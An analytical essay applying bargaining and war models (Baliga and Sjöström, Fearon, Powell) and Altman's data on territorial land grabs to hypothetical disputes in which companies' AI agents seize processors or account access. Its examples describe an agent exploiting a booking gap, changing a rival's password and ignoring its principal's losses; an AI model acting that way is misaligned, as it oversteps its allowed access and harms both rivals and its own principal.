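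It isn't obvious that a large first-mover advantage should have this effect, because it also makes a passive opponent more profitable to exploit. The fear of loss outweighs the hope of gain only because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the resource is worth little unless a player has nearly all of it, the hope of gain is stronger and aggression is always a substitute. It is also always a substitute when θ is zero or negative, or when φ is greater than u(½) − ½, which is about 0.207 for the square root. Below that cost, aggression becomes a complement once θ passes a threshold, which is about 0.278 at φ = 0.05 and 0.293 at φ = 0.2. (Baliga and Sjöström write that this threshold falls as φ rises. This looks like a slip, because their own derivatives make it rise, and only a rising threshold fits their conclusion that costlier conflict leaves less room for complements.)

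Whether reassurance helps prevent a fight depends on whether aggression is a complement or a substitute. If it is a complement, people make claims because they are afraid. A few players who would lose very little by claiming will claim whatever the other side does. Fear of them leads players who would lose slightly more to claim too, and so on up the range, so reassurance can prevent many claims. If aggression is a substitute, people make claims because they expect no resistance, and a side that tries to reassure the other by looking harmless makes itself a more attractive target.

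The effect of a defence also depends on whether the target would give way. Baliga and Sjöström give cybersecurity software as an example of an investment that reduces a player's own cost of conflict. A target that would have held out for some share now holds out for a larger one, so a claim against it is worth less. But if a target's cost of conflict is so high that it would concede everything, a small reduction doesn't change that. The reduction only makes the target readier to make claims itself, which makes the other side readier too if aggression is a complement.

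A target can also weaken its position by making its share more valuable. With θ = 0.1, an equally strong target that fights loses its half with probability 0.6, an expected loss of 0.3 of the resource. If it would lose less than that by conceding, then the more valuable its share is, the more reason it has to concede. For example, Birch might start its most important job on the disputed processors to show that it would never give them up, and Alder might correctly conclude that Birch could no longer risk a fight over them.

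### Why a costlier conflict can be more likely

In the table, the risk of conflict rises from 4.1% to 6.0% as φ goes from 0.05 to 0.4, then falls. A higher φ makes a collision worse for both sides, which discourages claims, but it also makes a lone target give up more, which encourages them. The second effect is stronger at first. Once φ + θ reaches one half, the target already concedes everything, so raising φ further can't make a claim any larger and only makes the players more cautious.

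Baliga and Sjöström think this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently convinced that the United States, faced with a fait accompli, would back down rather than risk a major war.

The expected loss from conflict can rise even when conflict becomes less frequent. When φ goes from 0.4 to 0.6, conflict becomes less likely, but each side loses 50% more when it occurs. Each side's expected loss, which is the probability of conflict multiplied by the loss per conflict, rises slightly, from 0.024 to 0.027.

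The risk of conflict can also rise and then fall as the weaker side gains strength. Suppose the weaker side holds the smaller share, and the shares match the strengths closely enough that both sides are equally likely to claim. If the weaker side becomes a little stronger, it claims more often and the other side claims less often. The first change outweighs the second, so conflict becomes more likely. If it becomes much stronger, the other side has little reason to claim or resist, and most claims end in a peaceful transfer.

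### When the loser gets another turn

So far the game has ended after one round. An extension adds a second round with the same stages, starting from the division reached in the first. A player that lost part of its share in the first round has more to gain from a claim in the second and less to lose, so it is more likely to make one.

In Baliga and Sjöström's example, there is no first-mover advantage, φ is 0.5, and a unit already held is worth three times as much as a unit taken from the other side. If the players care as much about the second round as about the first, neither side claims anything in the first round. In the second round, each side claims with probability 20%, and conflict occurs 4% of the time. If the players don't care about the future at all, the probabilities of a claim and of conflict are the same in the first round.

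Their formulas also show that, in this example, a successful taker's main risk is having to let the loser take the resource back. If one side enters the second round with 60% of the resource, the other side's probability of claiming rises from 20% to 35%, but the risk of conflict rises only from 4% to about 4.5%. If it enters with 75%, the other side claims 59% of the time, but the risk of conflict falls to 3%, because the side with the larger share has so little left to gain that it rarely makes a claim of its own.

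An agent that cares only about meeting Monday's deadline will ignore future losses. A strong player that starts with a very small share may seize resources even if it foresees later losses. Seizing is more tempting when the gain also makes the taker stronger in the next round.

### Taking more than the target will bear

A lone claimant in this game never provokes a fight, because it knows λ, θ, φ and the target's utility, so it can calculate η and claim exactly as much as the target will tolerate. Conflict occurs only when two claims are made at once. Real claimants do misjudge their targets. In January 1778, Joseph of Austria quietly sent troops into Bavaria, believing that old Frederick of Prussia had gout and would not fight. Frederick did fight, in the War of the Bavarian Succession.

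Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge the problem at the end of their paper and suggest making the target's cost of conflict private. The same economists set out a game of this kind, which goes back to the political scientist James Fearon, in a later survey (Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*). One side moves first. The target's cost of conflict is either low, φ_L, or high, φ_H, and the taker knows only that it is high with probability h. The taker can make a modest claim that either kind of target accepts, or an ambitious one that only a high-cost target accepts. If its own cost of conflict is φ_A, the ambitious claim is better for it when

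hφ_H − (1 − h)φ_A > φ_L

and conflict then follows with probability 1 − h.

Suppose the two sides are equally strong, value is proportional to share, and fighting costs the target either 0.1 or 0.4. A low-cost target insists on keeping 0.4 of the resource, while a high-cost target settles for 0.1. The taker can therefore claim 0.6 safely, or claim 0.9 and risk a fight. If fighting would cost the taker 0.2, it claims 0.9 only when h, the probability that the target's cost is high, is above one half. At h = 0.6 it claims 0.9, and 40% of its claims end in conflict even though nobody else has claimed anything.

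The taker's own loss from conflict has a large effect on the outcome. At h = 0.3, a taker that would lose 0.2 makes the safe claim and there is never a conflict, but a taker that would lose nothing makes the ambitious claim, and conflict follows 70% of the time. An AI agent that ignores its principal's losses acts like the taker with nothing to lose. This is perhaps the most worrying result in either game, because it doesn't require the agent to be hostile or mistaken about the odds.

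Strength may also encourage overreach. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* concludes that stronger states make riskier demands and so fail more often, and that they ask for less, and so are more likely to succeed, when they believe the target is resolute. The paper covers demands backed by threats rather than seizures, but a taker also has to decide how much to take. In the game with two kinds of target, strength has no such effect, because it drops out of the condition for making the ambitious claim. The two results would be consistent if stronger states also expected smaller losses from a war, as they probably do.

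A mediator can sometimes remove the danger. If only the costs of conflict are private, it can propose dividing the resource in proportion to strength, which every player prefers to fighting. The data centre could do this for Alder and Birch. If the target's strength is also private, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace, because a weak target would pretend to be strong to get a larger share. Suppose a target has a 30% chance of being strong, its chance of winning is 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and each side's cost of conflict is 0.1. The formula in *Causes of War* gives a probability of conflict of at least 11%, however the two sides negotiate.

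### Why take the resource without asking

In the political scientist Ahmer Tarar's 2016 model of the military fait accompli, the two causes of seizures are uncertainty about the target and the value of surprise. An article in War on the Rocks describes the tactic in Tarar's account as the result of a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it.

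A simple example, with numbers that are not Tarar's, shows how surprise can create such a problem. Alder and Birch are equally strong, a conflict would lower each one's payoff by 0.1, and value is proportional to share. If Alder asks for more processors and threatens to fight for them, Birch secures its account and insists on keeping 0.4, so Alder ends up with 0.6. If Alder seizes them without warning, it has a first-mover advantage of 0.2. Birch then settles for 0.2, and Alder gets 0.8, minus, say, 0.1 for making the seizure.

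Both companies would prefer an agreement that gives Alder 0.75 and Birch 0.25. But as soon as Alder proposes this, Birch knows a seizure is coming, secures its account and refuses to accept less than 0.4. To reach the agreement, Birch would have to promise to leave the account unprotected while they talked. Alder has no reason to believe such a promise, so it takes the processors without asking.

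Surprise explains why the taker doesn't negotiate, but not why the target would fight. In this example, Birch gives way. A fight follows only if Alder has also misjudged Birch, or if Birch has made a claim of its own. The War on the Rocks article mentions Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, a fait accompli that came all at once and without a threat. Britain and France tried to reverse it by force within months.

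### If the resource is compute or access

States and AI agents probably differ most in what it takes to make a claim. A state that occupies an island has to pay for ships and soldiers and face other governments. An agent that extends a booking only sends a few commands, and it may ignore the later consequences for its principal. If agents on both sides can make claims this easily, the bottom rows of the table are a better guide than the top ones, and conflict is several times more likely.

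Strength would also mean something different in a dispute over processors, where the winner is usually whoever the data centre or a court supports. Suppose Birch has a valid booking and would win with probability 0.9 if both sides contested the block. With θ = 0.1 and φ = 0.05, fighting is worth 0.75 to Birch, more than the 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) that its original half is worth. Birch would therefore fight over any claim by Alder's agent, however small.

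Every seizure would then lead to what Baliga and Sjöström call conflict, but here that conflict may only be a support ticket asking the data centre to clear the block. The target in their game can only concede or fight for the whole resource, whereas Birch can take back exactly what it lost. The rate of conflict in their game is therefore a poor measure of escalation where both sides obey a third party. It is a better measure between governments, or between agents that respond before anyone can appeal.

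Compute is divisible, but its marginal value may not diminish smoothly. If Birch needs at least 1,500 processors for a training run, the first 1,499 are worth little for that run and the 1,500th is worth a great deal. Aggression is then more likely to be a substitute, and a claim that leaves Birch with 160 processors is about as bad for it as one that leaves it with none. For a company with many small jobs, each extra processor is worth a little less than the last, and the square root is a fair approximation of their total value.

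Money fits the model more easily. *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller, 2020) applies the idea of the fait accompli to North Korea, which had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes by forcing transfers of funds from banks and cryptocurrency businesses. The thief gains what the victim loses, as in the model. Once the thief has moved the money out of reach, the victim has little chance of winning it back, so θ is large.

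Access fits the model worst, because the two shares need not add up to one. If an agent copies Birch's password, Birch can still log in, and it can easily end the agent's access by changing the password, without the agent's cooperation. But if the agent changes the password first, Birch is locked out of everything the account controls, and the first-mover advantage is almost total until the data centre steps in.

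## How often seizures of territory have led to war

The percentages in Baliga and Sjöström's game come from invented values, but seizures of land have been counted. Dan Altman, the political scientist who used the example of a stolen wallet to explain the fait accompli, has collected cases since 1918 in which one state took part of another's territory. In a manuscript that covers cases up to 2015, 36% of the first seizures led to war. That is far too low to say that seizures "reliably" lead to war, but the figure depends on several decisions about what to count and on how carefully states chose what to take.

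### What counts as a land grab

Altman uses "land grab" for a military deployment that takes a limited part of another state's territory with the aim of keeping it. A patrol that crosses a border and then returns is not a land grab. In slides that the American research company NSI (2018) published, he measures each strategy for gaining territory by counting one kind of event: attempts to conquer entire states for brute force, cessions made under threat for coercion, and land grabs for the fait accompli. He leaves overseas colonies out of the comparison.

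Iraq's invasion of Kuwait doesn't count as a land grab because Iraq took the whole country. Leaving out such cases probably lowers the share of seizures that led to war, since a state fighting for its existence has every reason to resist. Excluding them is still right here, because a state that tries to take all of another isn't counting on it to let the matter drop. A case can be hard to classify when the invading troops stop early and nobody knows whether they meant to go on.

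If the target immediately takes the land back, Altman records a second, retaliatory land grab. The manuscript lists 105 land grabs, 77 initial and 28 retaliatory. The published version, *By fait accompli, not coercion*, counts 112 through 2016. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) divides these into 84 distinct seizures and 28 immediate attempts to retake the land.

Altman counts a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, which excludes some serious fights. In January 1974, Chinese and South Vietnamese ships fought over the Paracel Islands and dozens of sailors died. This was an escalation, but it falls below the threshold for a war. The Falklands War of 1982 is a borderline case. The usual official figures are 649 Argentine and 255 British servicemen killed, a total of 904, but the Correlates of War project, the standard list of modern wars,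 still includes it. The 36% therefore covers only fairly large wars, and the share of seizures that led to any deadly fighting is probably higher.

### How the seizures ended

Of the 77 initial land grabs, 28 became wars. By the manuscript's table of cases, about 30 led to neither a war nor an immediate counter-seizure. In the remaining 19 or so, the target moved to retake the land and the fighting stayed below the threshold for a war. Retaliatory land grabs also happened to number 28, but they only partly overlap with the 28 cases that became wars.

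About 61% of seizures led to a war, a counter-seizure or both, so a state that seizes land should expect someone to try to force it out. But this report does not count retaking the same territory as escalation, and only 36% of seizures ended in a war.

With 77 cases, chance could have moved the rate a good deal. If we treat them as a random draw from all the seizures that might have happened, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter to just under a half. The seven seizures added in the revision for publication make little difference. If the manuscript's cases kept their coding, the rate would be 33% if none of the seven became a war and 42% if all of them did.

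Only 52 of the 105 land grabs still held when the dispute ended, and 42 held without interruption for ten years. These figures are hard to interpret because they include retaliatory land grabs, and a seizure and a counter-seizure of the same ground can't both last. Depending on how many of the 52 were retaliatory, the original taker still held the land at the end of between 24 and 52 of the 77 disputes (31% to 68%).

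The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, because most attempts to reverse a land grab succeed. Those who seize land tend to expect an easy gain. When the target turns out to be more determined than they thought, and other countries less sympathetic, many give the land up rather than face the consequences of keeping it. Colas (2022), an American army officer, draws a similar lesson from Altman's research in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*. He says that a vigorous military response while the seizure is under way is often enough to make it fail, and that the conflict can end there.

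In roughly a third of cases, the target does not immediately try to reverse the seizure, which is close to the 39% (30 of 77) calculated from Altman's table. Targets seem to hold back only when the territory is not vital to them and they expect to gain something by waiting, such as a broader settlement or the freedom to deal with a more pressing threat. The target in Baliga and Sjöström's game considers only the resource and what it would lose by fighting for it, but real governments apparently also consider what else they could do with the army.

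A state that wants land can also threaten war instead of seizing it. Altman found only thirteen publicly declared threats that produced a cession of territory between 1918 and 2016, and only two of those came after 1945, compared with 82 land grabs. These figures compare only gains, so they don't show that seizing land is safer than threatening war. That would also require data on the threats that failed and the wars that followed them. The count of thirteen also excludes land given up after private warnings.

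If 82 of the 112 land grabs took place from 1945 onward and the other 30 in the preceding 27 years, the rate was about 1.1 a year in both periods. These totals come from The National Interest, and they don't support its description of land grabs as "on the rise". The number of states roughly tripled in the meantime, so the average state has become less likely to grab land.

### Smaller and emptier targets

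How states seize territory has changed more than how often they do it. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) reports that before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Today they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

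Many scholars credit the decline of conquest to a norm of territorial integrity, the shared understanding that states do not take each other's land by force. Altman disagrees, because such a norm should also have reduced seizures of small, empty places, and those have not declined. He concludes that states are restrained by an aversion to acts likely to start a war, which would mean that governments take whatever territory they think they can get without one.

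Colas mentions two reasons why garrisons may matter, and they are hard to tell apart. Soldiers can act as a tripwire, because killing or capturing them makes it difficult for their government not to respond. But governments also tend to station soldiers on land they already care about. If only the second reason holds, putting soldiers on land that a government doesn't value would not make it more likely to fight for that land. Under either explanation, seizing undefended places is probably safer, and most faits accomplis after 1990 targeted such places.

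Unclear ownership also helps the taker. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. In such places a taker can gain ground without plainly crossing a line that the other side has promised to defend. The gap in the booking system that Alder's agent used is a similar grey area.

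Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the desire for resources or for land where ethnic kin live cannot account for most of the conquest attempts since 1945. They think people more often seize territory in order to be seen seizing it. These seizures often begin with military officers who take small pieces of disputed land to seek promotion or political office, especially where the army has a lot of political power.

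If Altman and Lee are right, many seizures are started by officers whose interests differ from the state's. The officer gets the promotion, while the state bears the losses if the target fights. Such officers seem to be real examples of the taker with nothing to lose in the game with two kinds of target.

*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, models an embattled government that seizes land to improve its standing at home. In the model, the government makes land grabs with a greater risk of escalation when it is badly informed about its opponent and at high risk of overthrow. The thesis also reports statistical tests in which domestic turbulence leads to more land grabs.

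### The Falklands, Kargil and Crimea

Argentina, Pakistan and Russia each took territory believing they could keep it without a major war, but they were wrong about different things.

On 2 April 1982, Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic with about 1,800 inhabitants. The military government in Buenos Aires was facing an economic crisis and growing protests. It expected Britain to protest and then negotiate. It had some grounds for this, since Britain had announced that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship from the area. The invaders tried not to kill any of the small garrison of Royal Marines, and killed none.

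Britain sent a fleet anyway, and the Argentine forces on the islands surrendered on 14 June. Argentina had misjudged both Britain's willingness to fight and how others would react. Within a day of the invasion, the United Nations Security Council demanded an Argentine withdrawal, and at the end of April the United States, which Argentina had hoped would stay neutral, sided with Britain. The seizure was almost bloodless but still led to war. The islands had both a population and a garrison, and land grabs are less likely to cause a war when the territory has neither.

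Pakistan chose a target that looked much safer because it was undefended and almost uninhabited. In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between Pakistan and India, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left because of the cold. India discovered the intrusion in May 1999, and the fighting that followed killed 527 Indian soldiers, by India's count, and at least several hundred Pakistanis.

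Pakistan's mistake was partly to underestimate how much India valued the heights, which overlook the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. An empty post there was worth far more to India than one elsewhere. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan's planners also seem to have assumed that India would not dare to fight hard and that alarmed foreign governments would impose a ceasefire while Pakistan still held the posts. Foreign governments were alarmed, but they pressed Pakistan to withdraw, and its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to do so after meeting President Clinton on 4 July.

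India responded with artillery and air strikes but ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control. It was trying to do little more than retake the posts, so the conflict became far more intense but not much wider. Kargil also fits Altman and Lee's account fairly well. A small group of Pakistani generals planned the operation, and how much they told Sharif remains in dispute. One of them, the army chief Pervez Musharraf, suffered no lasting damage to his career and overthrew Sharif that October.

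Crimea is the case in which the taker judged the immediate response correctly. From late February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia took control of the peninsula, and Russia annexed it on 18 March. Colas reports that Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. The territory was large and populated, and thousands of Ukrainian service personnel were stationed there. But Ukraine's president had fled days earlier, and the new government had to worry about an attack on the rest of the country. A more pressing threat like this is one of the conditions under which targets show restraint.

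In January 2018, The National Interest presented Russia's seizure of Crimea as a successful limited gain, and added that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had sought Kyiv as well. Russia did seek Kyiv when it invaded from several directions on 24 February 2022, and Ukraine fought. According to National Security Journal, Russian troops captured an airfield near Kyiv but could not use it to fly in reinforcements, and the armoured column sent from Belarus to the city then stalled. QOSHE's *The Follies of Predicting War* (2026) notes that the war entered its fifth year in February 2026.

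It is unclear whether the seizure of Crimea caused this war. It helped Russia to fight it, since the troops who overran much of southern Ukraine in the first week came from the peninsula. The easy success of 2014 may also have persuaded the Russian leadership that Ukraine would collapse and that Western governments would again do little beyond imposing sanctions. Ukraine never accepted the loss and spent the following years rebuilding its army. But Russia's aims in 2022 went far beyond Crimea. Colas points to President Putin's essay of July 2021, in which he claims that Russians and Ukrainians have always been one people, and a leader who believes that has a reason to invade whether or not he already holds the peninsula.

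Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 probably contributed to its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia escalated to take more territory, whereas the usual pattern is for the target to escalate to recover what it lost, as in the Falklands and at Kargil. A count of how targets respond to seizures would miss escalation by the side that took the territory, even if it covered the right years.

Seizures other than Crimea's have also led to war after long delays. Azerbaijan's war with Armenia in 2020, which Öztürk lists among the recent wars rooted in territorial disputes, was largely an attempt to recover land that Azerbaijan had lost by 1994. A loss that looks settled after ten years may still lead to war once the losing side becomes stronger.

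### Which way the 36% is biased

Takers tend to pick targets that they expect to give way, so the 36% is probably too low for a taker that chooses without considering whether the target will give way. Suppose, using invented rates, that 27% of land grabs in grey areas and 54% of those elsewhere lead to war. With two-thirds of land grabs in grey areas, the overall rate is 36%. If takers ignored this difference and only one in five targets were in a grey area, the overall rate would be about 49%, even though no individual place had become more dangerous to take. The correction would be smaller if many takers already choose badly, as officers who mainly want to be seen acting probably do.

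Unnoticed seizures make the recorded rate too high. If Altman's search had missed 23 seizures, the true rate would be 28 in 100. It probably did miss some, such as when a border post moved a few hundred metres up an unpatrolled valley. But states watch their borders and complain about losses, so for territory this effect is probably weaker than the first. For computer systems it could easily be stronger, since an intruder can copy files or use processing time for months without the owner knowing.

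Counting only fighting that follows directly from a seizure leaves out delayed wars and so lowers the recorded rate. The annexation of Crimea, for example, was followed within weeks by a war in eastern Ukraine that killed about 14,000 people before the full invasion in 2022. That earlier war can be counted as a consequence of the seizure or as a separate conflict. Reclassifying one case from peace to war would raise the rate only from 36% to 38%, but reclassifying several would make a larger difference.

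The published research note counts only land grabs that took territory, so it would exclude a landing party that the defenders drove off the beach. Excluding attempts that failed at the outset could bias the figure either way, since some end without a war and others start one. Altman's newer data should help because they count attempts. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, he now has 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. That total can't simply replace the 77, because it covers conquest more broadly, including attempts on entire states. The book attributes many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis in which the side taking territory miscalculated. This fits the Falklands and Kargil, but it doesn't show what share of seizures led to war.

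Some of the 28 wars would probably have happened without a seizure, and other territorial disputes offer a rough comparison. Among 209 territorial claims in Asia and Oceania between 1816 and 2001, those that began with a military incursion or an earlier loss of land were more likely to turn violent than claims with no such history. Claims that arose when a country became independent, which need not involve a seizure, were also more likely to turn violent. Taking land therefore seems to make a dispute more dangerous, but other circumstances can too.

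Even a perfectly measured rate would apply only to a particular kind of seizure. War on the Rocks cautions that most of Altman's cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration, and doubts about extending them to a major prize such as Taiwan seem justified. Processors in a busy data centre have an important difference from such land, because somebody is usually waiting to use them.

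## Resources that make the taker stronger, and the case for attacking early

Processors also differ from a remote island in that whoever holds them can use them to get more. A company with more compute can train better models, earn more from them and rent more processors. An agent that breaks into one account may find the passwords to several others. The target of such a seizure loses the resource and faces a stronger opponent next time, so it may fight over something it would otherwise have let go. It may even launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects the other side to be stronger later.

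### When power shifts faster than a deal can follow

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, fights occur because two claims collide or because the taker doesn't know how much the target will tolerate. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows that two sides can also fight when neither is uncertain about the other. He gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which kept making concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him.

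Powell considers two sides that share a resource worth 1 in each period. Either side can fight at any time to settle the division for good, but fighting destroys part of the value. Neither can commit to a future division. A benefit in the next period is worth δ times as much as one now, where δ is less than 1, so the resource is worth V = 1/(1 − δ) in total.

Suppose Alder is about to become stronger. Let a(t) be what Alder can expect from fighting in period t, and b(t) what Birch can expect. To keep Birch from fighting now, Alder must offer it at least b(t). Alder can let Birch have everything in the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, though, Alder will never accept less than a(t+1), because it could get that much by fighting. The most that Birch can count on is therefore

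1 + δ[V − a(t+1)]

and Birch fights if b(t) is larger. Since 1 + δV = V, this is the same as

δa(t+1) − a(t) > V − [a(t) + b(t)]

The left side measures how much Alder's power increases in one period, and the right side is the surplus the two parties save by not fighting. Bargaining fails when the increase exceeds the surplus.

In the simplest case, Alder would win a fight with probability p now and p + Δ from the next period on, and fighting destroys a share d of all present and future value. If both sides are patient, so that δ is close to 1, the condition becomes

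Δ(1 − d) > d

At d = 0.2, Δ must exceed 0.25.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, could fight a price war over customers. Each would have an even chance of winning today, and the war would destroy a fifth of the market's value, so fighting now is worth 0.4 per period to Birch. If Alder's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8, Alder will later insist on 0.64 of the market, leaving Birch with 0.36, so Birch starts the price war now. If Alder's chance will rise only to 0.7, Birch can expect to keep 0.44 and does better to wait. Both companies would prefer a permanent equal split to a price war, but Alder cannot commit to accepting half once it is stronger.

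The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose Alder's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and δ is 0.9. If the whole rise comes in one period, Birch fights, because even getting the whole market now would not make up for what it will lose later. If the rise comes in eight equal steps, Alder can keep the peace by leaving Birch 76% of the market in the first period, slightly less each period until it reaches 48% in the eighth, and 8% after that. Birch then does as well as it would by fighting, and Alder does better. This stops working when δ is above about 0.98, because temporary concessions then count for too little to make up for a permanent decline.

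In Baliga and Sjöström's game, making conflict more damaging can make it more frequent. Under Powell's condition, however, less destructive fighting always makes a preventive attack more tempting. If fighting destroyed only 2% of the value, a rise of just over two percentage points in the other side's chance of winning would be enough to meet the condition. This is a reason to worry about computer sabotage, which usually destroys far less than a war does.

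Powell also describes a reason to fight that requires no shift in power. Guarding against an attack uses up resources in every period, and a side may prefer to fight once to end the need for it. If Alder and Birch each hold half of a resource and would have an even chance of winning a fight that destroyed a fifth of it, each would rather fight than use more than a tenth of the resource to guard its half forever.

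One objection to Powell's condition is that if Alder is about to become too strong, it could offer to give up some of its strength, for example by returning processors or agreeing to a limit on how many it uses. This would work if Birch could check that Alder had kept its word and if Alder could not quickly go back on it. When either is in doubt, Birch has no more reason to trust this offer than Alder's other promises.

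### Small gains and sudden jumps

In Powell's simplest case, Alder grows stronger whatever Birch does. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies a taker that grows stronger only through what it takes. In each period the taker chooses a new division of territory and presents it as a fait accompli, and the target either accepts it or goes to war. If the target fights at once, its chances depend on the old division, because the taker hasn't yet had time to use its gains militarily.

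Fearon proves that the target won't fight over the first strip of land, even though it knows that each loss makes the next one harder to resist. The proof assumes that the territory is finely divisible, neither side likes to gamble, and the chance of winning changes smoothly with the amount of territory held. Under these conditions, the taker can always find a slice so small that the target is no better off fighting for it.

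In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Each slice is then c(1 − δ)², where c is the target's cost of war. If δ is 0.9 and a war would cost the target as much as one period's use of all the territory, each slice is 1% of the total. If territory had no effect on power, the taker would take 10% at once and stop. Because the target fears becoming weaker, it concedes much less at a time, but it eventually loses everything. A taker that starts with half the territory has all of it after about 50 periods.

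Whether the taking stops depends on how strongly territory affects power. If the taker's chance of winning rises only half as fast as its share, it stops at 70% in this example. If the chance rises twice as fast, a taker that starts with more than 40% eventually gets everything, while one that starts with less has to give up nearly all it has. A count of escalations in these disputes would be zero, even though some of them end with one side eliminated.

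This result no longer holds if taking a piece of territory makes the taker's power jump. Suppose a river separates the two states, and an army that has crossed it can quickly overrun the other side. The first strip of land beyond the river may be worthless in itself, but whoever concedes it will have to concede much more in the next period. Both sides would gain by avoiding a war, but the taker can't credibly promise to stop there, so the target fights. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as an example of such land. The heights above the road to Ladakh, which Pakistan seized in the Kargil conflict, are probably another.

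In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause a war if both sides are patient enough and the taker would rather fight than live with what it already has. Powell traces this to the assumption that the sides suffer the losses from a war only once, which makes those losses negligible compared with the value of an endless future. If war instead destroys a share d of all future value, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 when d is 0.2. Powell considers jumps of that size less plausible, and his version fits better with the many small land grabs that never became wars.

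### Does compute bring jumps in power?

Compute comes in small units, and a model trained with 1% more of it is usually only very slightly better, which suggests that gains will be smooth. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Fearon gives further reasons to expect smooth gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most kinds of task at least as well as people. Even if such a system designed a brilliant weapon, people would still have to build factories, change production and settle thousands of small disagreements about how to use it, which would give rivals time to respond.

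Fearon's main argument rests on nuclear weapons, which protect North Korea from invasion by much richer states even though its economy is tiny. He thinks AGI is very unlikely to let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because thousands of steps would have to go right without a prior test. He doesn't expect a perfect defence either, since a state could smuggle bombs across a border if its missiles no longer got through. He therefore doubts that reaching AGI first would bring a "discontinuous leap in classical military advantage". His argument is strongest for the conquest of nuclear-armed states. He accepts that AI could help an army take marginal territory or defeat a state without nuclear weapons, and his argument doesn't apply to a company like Birch, which has no nuclear weapons.

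A lead may also not last long. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, note that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. They conclude that the United States should collaborate with China instead of racing. There is much less reason to fight over a shift in power if a rival can catch up within months, whereas Powell's simple case assumes that the shift is permanent.

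The best argument for jumps is that some uses of compute have thresholds. Birch's training run, which needs at least 1,500 processors, is a small example. A much larger one would be an AI system that can improve itself, an ability that the RAND researcher Karl Mueller includes in his definition of AGI in an essay for the same collection. A modest increase in compute could then start a process that produced much larger gains. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of whether states could deter one another from building AI far beyond human ability, acknowledges that a breakthrough in algorithms might take China by surprise, but says this would be unexpected given the fairly steady progress so far.

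Whether a change in power counts as a jump also depends on how quickly the other side can respond. Powell's Δ is the change in power over one period, and a period is the time it takes to notice a change and act on it. If a government needs a year to find out about a system's progress and decide what to do, steady monthly improvement could look like a jump. IAPS expects that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the fastest progress takes months to years.

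When today's agents seize resources, a jump in power seems more likely to come from access than from compute. Two thousand processors would hardly alter the balance between two large companies, and certainly not by 25 percentage points. But one administrator's password can give an outsider control of an entire network. If these models are right, companies should be more willing to fight over a stolen password than over a weekend of unauthorized computing.

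### Gains that the other side cannot see

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro drop Powell and Fearon's assumption that each side can see how strong the other is becoming. In their model, a state chooses whether to build up its power, and its rival may or may not detect the attempt. If the attempt is visible and the gain would be large enough to justify an attack, the state expects to be attacked and doesn't try, so there is no war. If the attempt can be hidden, the state may be tempted to make it, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone.

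A simple example shows how often such attacks hit the wrong target. Suppose Alder can secretly build something that would make Birch lose 0.5, and Birch can prevent this by attacking, at a loss of 0.1. Attacking is worthwhile for Birch if it thinks the chance that Alder is building is above one in five. If Alder never built, Birch would never attack and Alder could build safely, but if Alder always built, Birch would always attack. Alder therefore builds just often enough to keep Birch's suspicion at one in five, and Birch sometimes attacks. Four out of five of these attacks hit Alder when it has built nothing. If Birch lost only 0.05 by attacking, nine out of ten would.

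Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the Iraq War. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 believing it had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found none. In the model, a government can attack an innocent suspect even when it has judged the odds correctly, so a mistaken invasion doesn't require the bad intelligence or bad faith that many people blame for this one.

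AI development is easy to hide in some respects, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the software running in it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so checking treaty compliance would mean prying into a country's military and economic secrets. Sarah Kreps believes the greatest danger is a long period before AGI during which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so she suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer.

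Miles Brundage, in the same collection, objects that speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. He would rather reduce the secrecy by requiring them to account for how they use their computing power, until little "dark compute" remains. Debs and Monteiro's model supports this remedy, at least if the accounts are accurate. It gives less support to speed, since a fast build-up that stays hidden is more frightening than a slow one.

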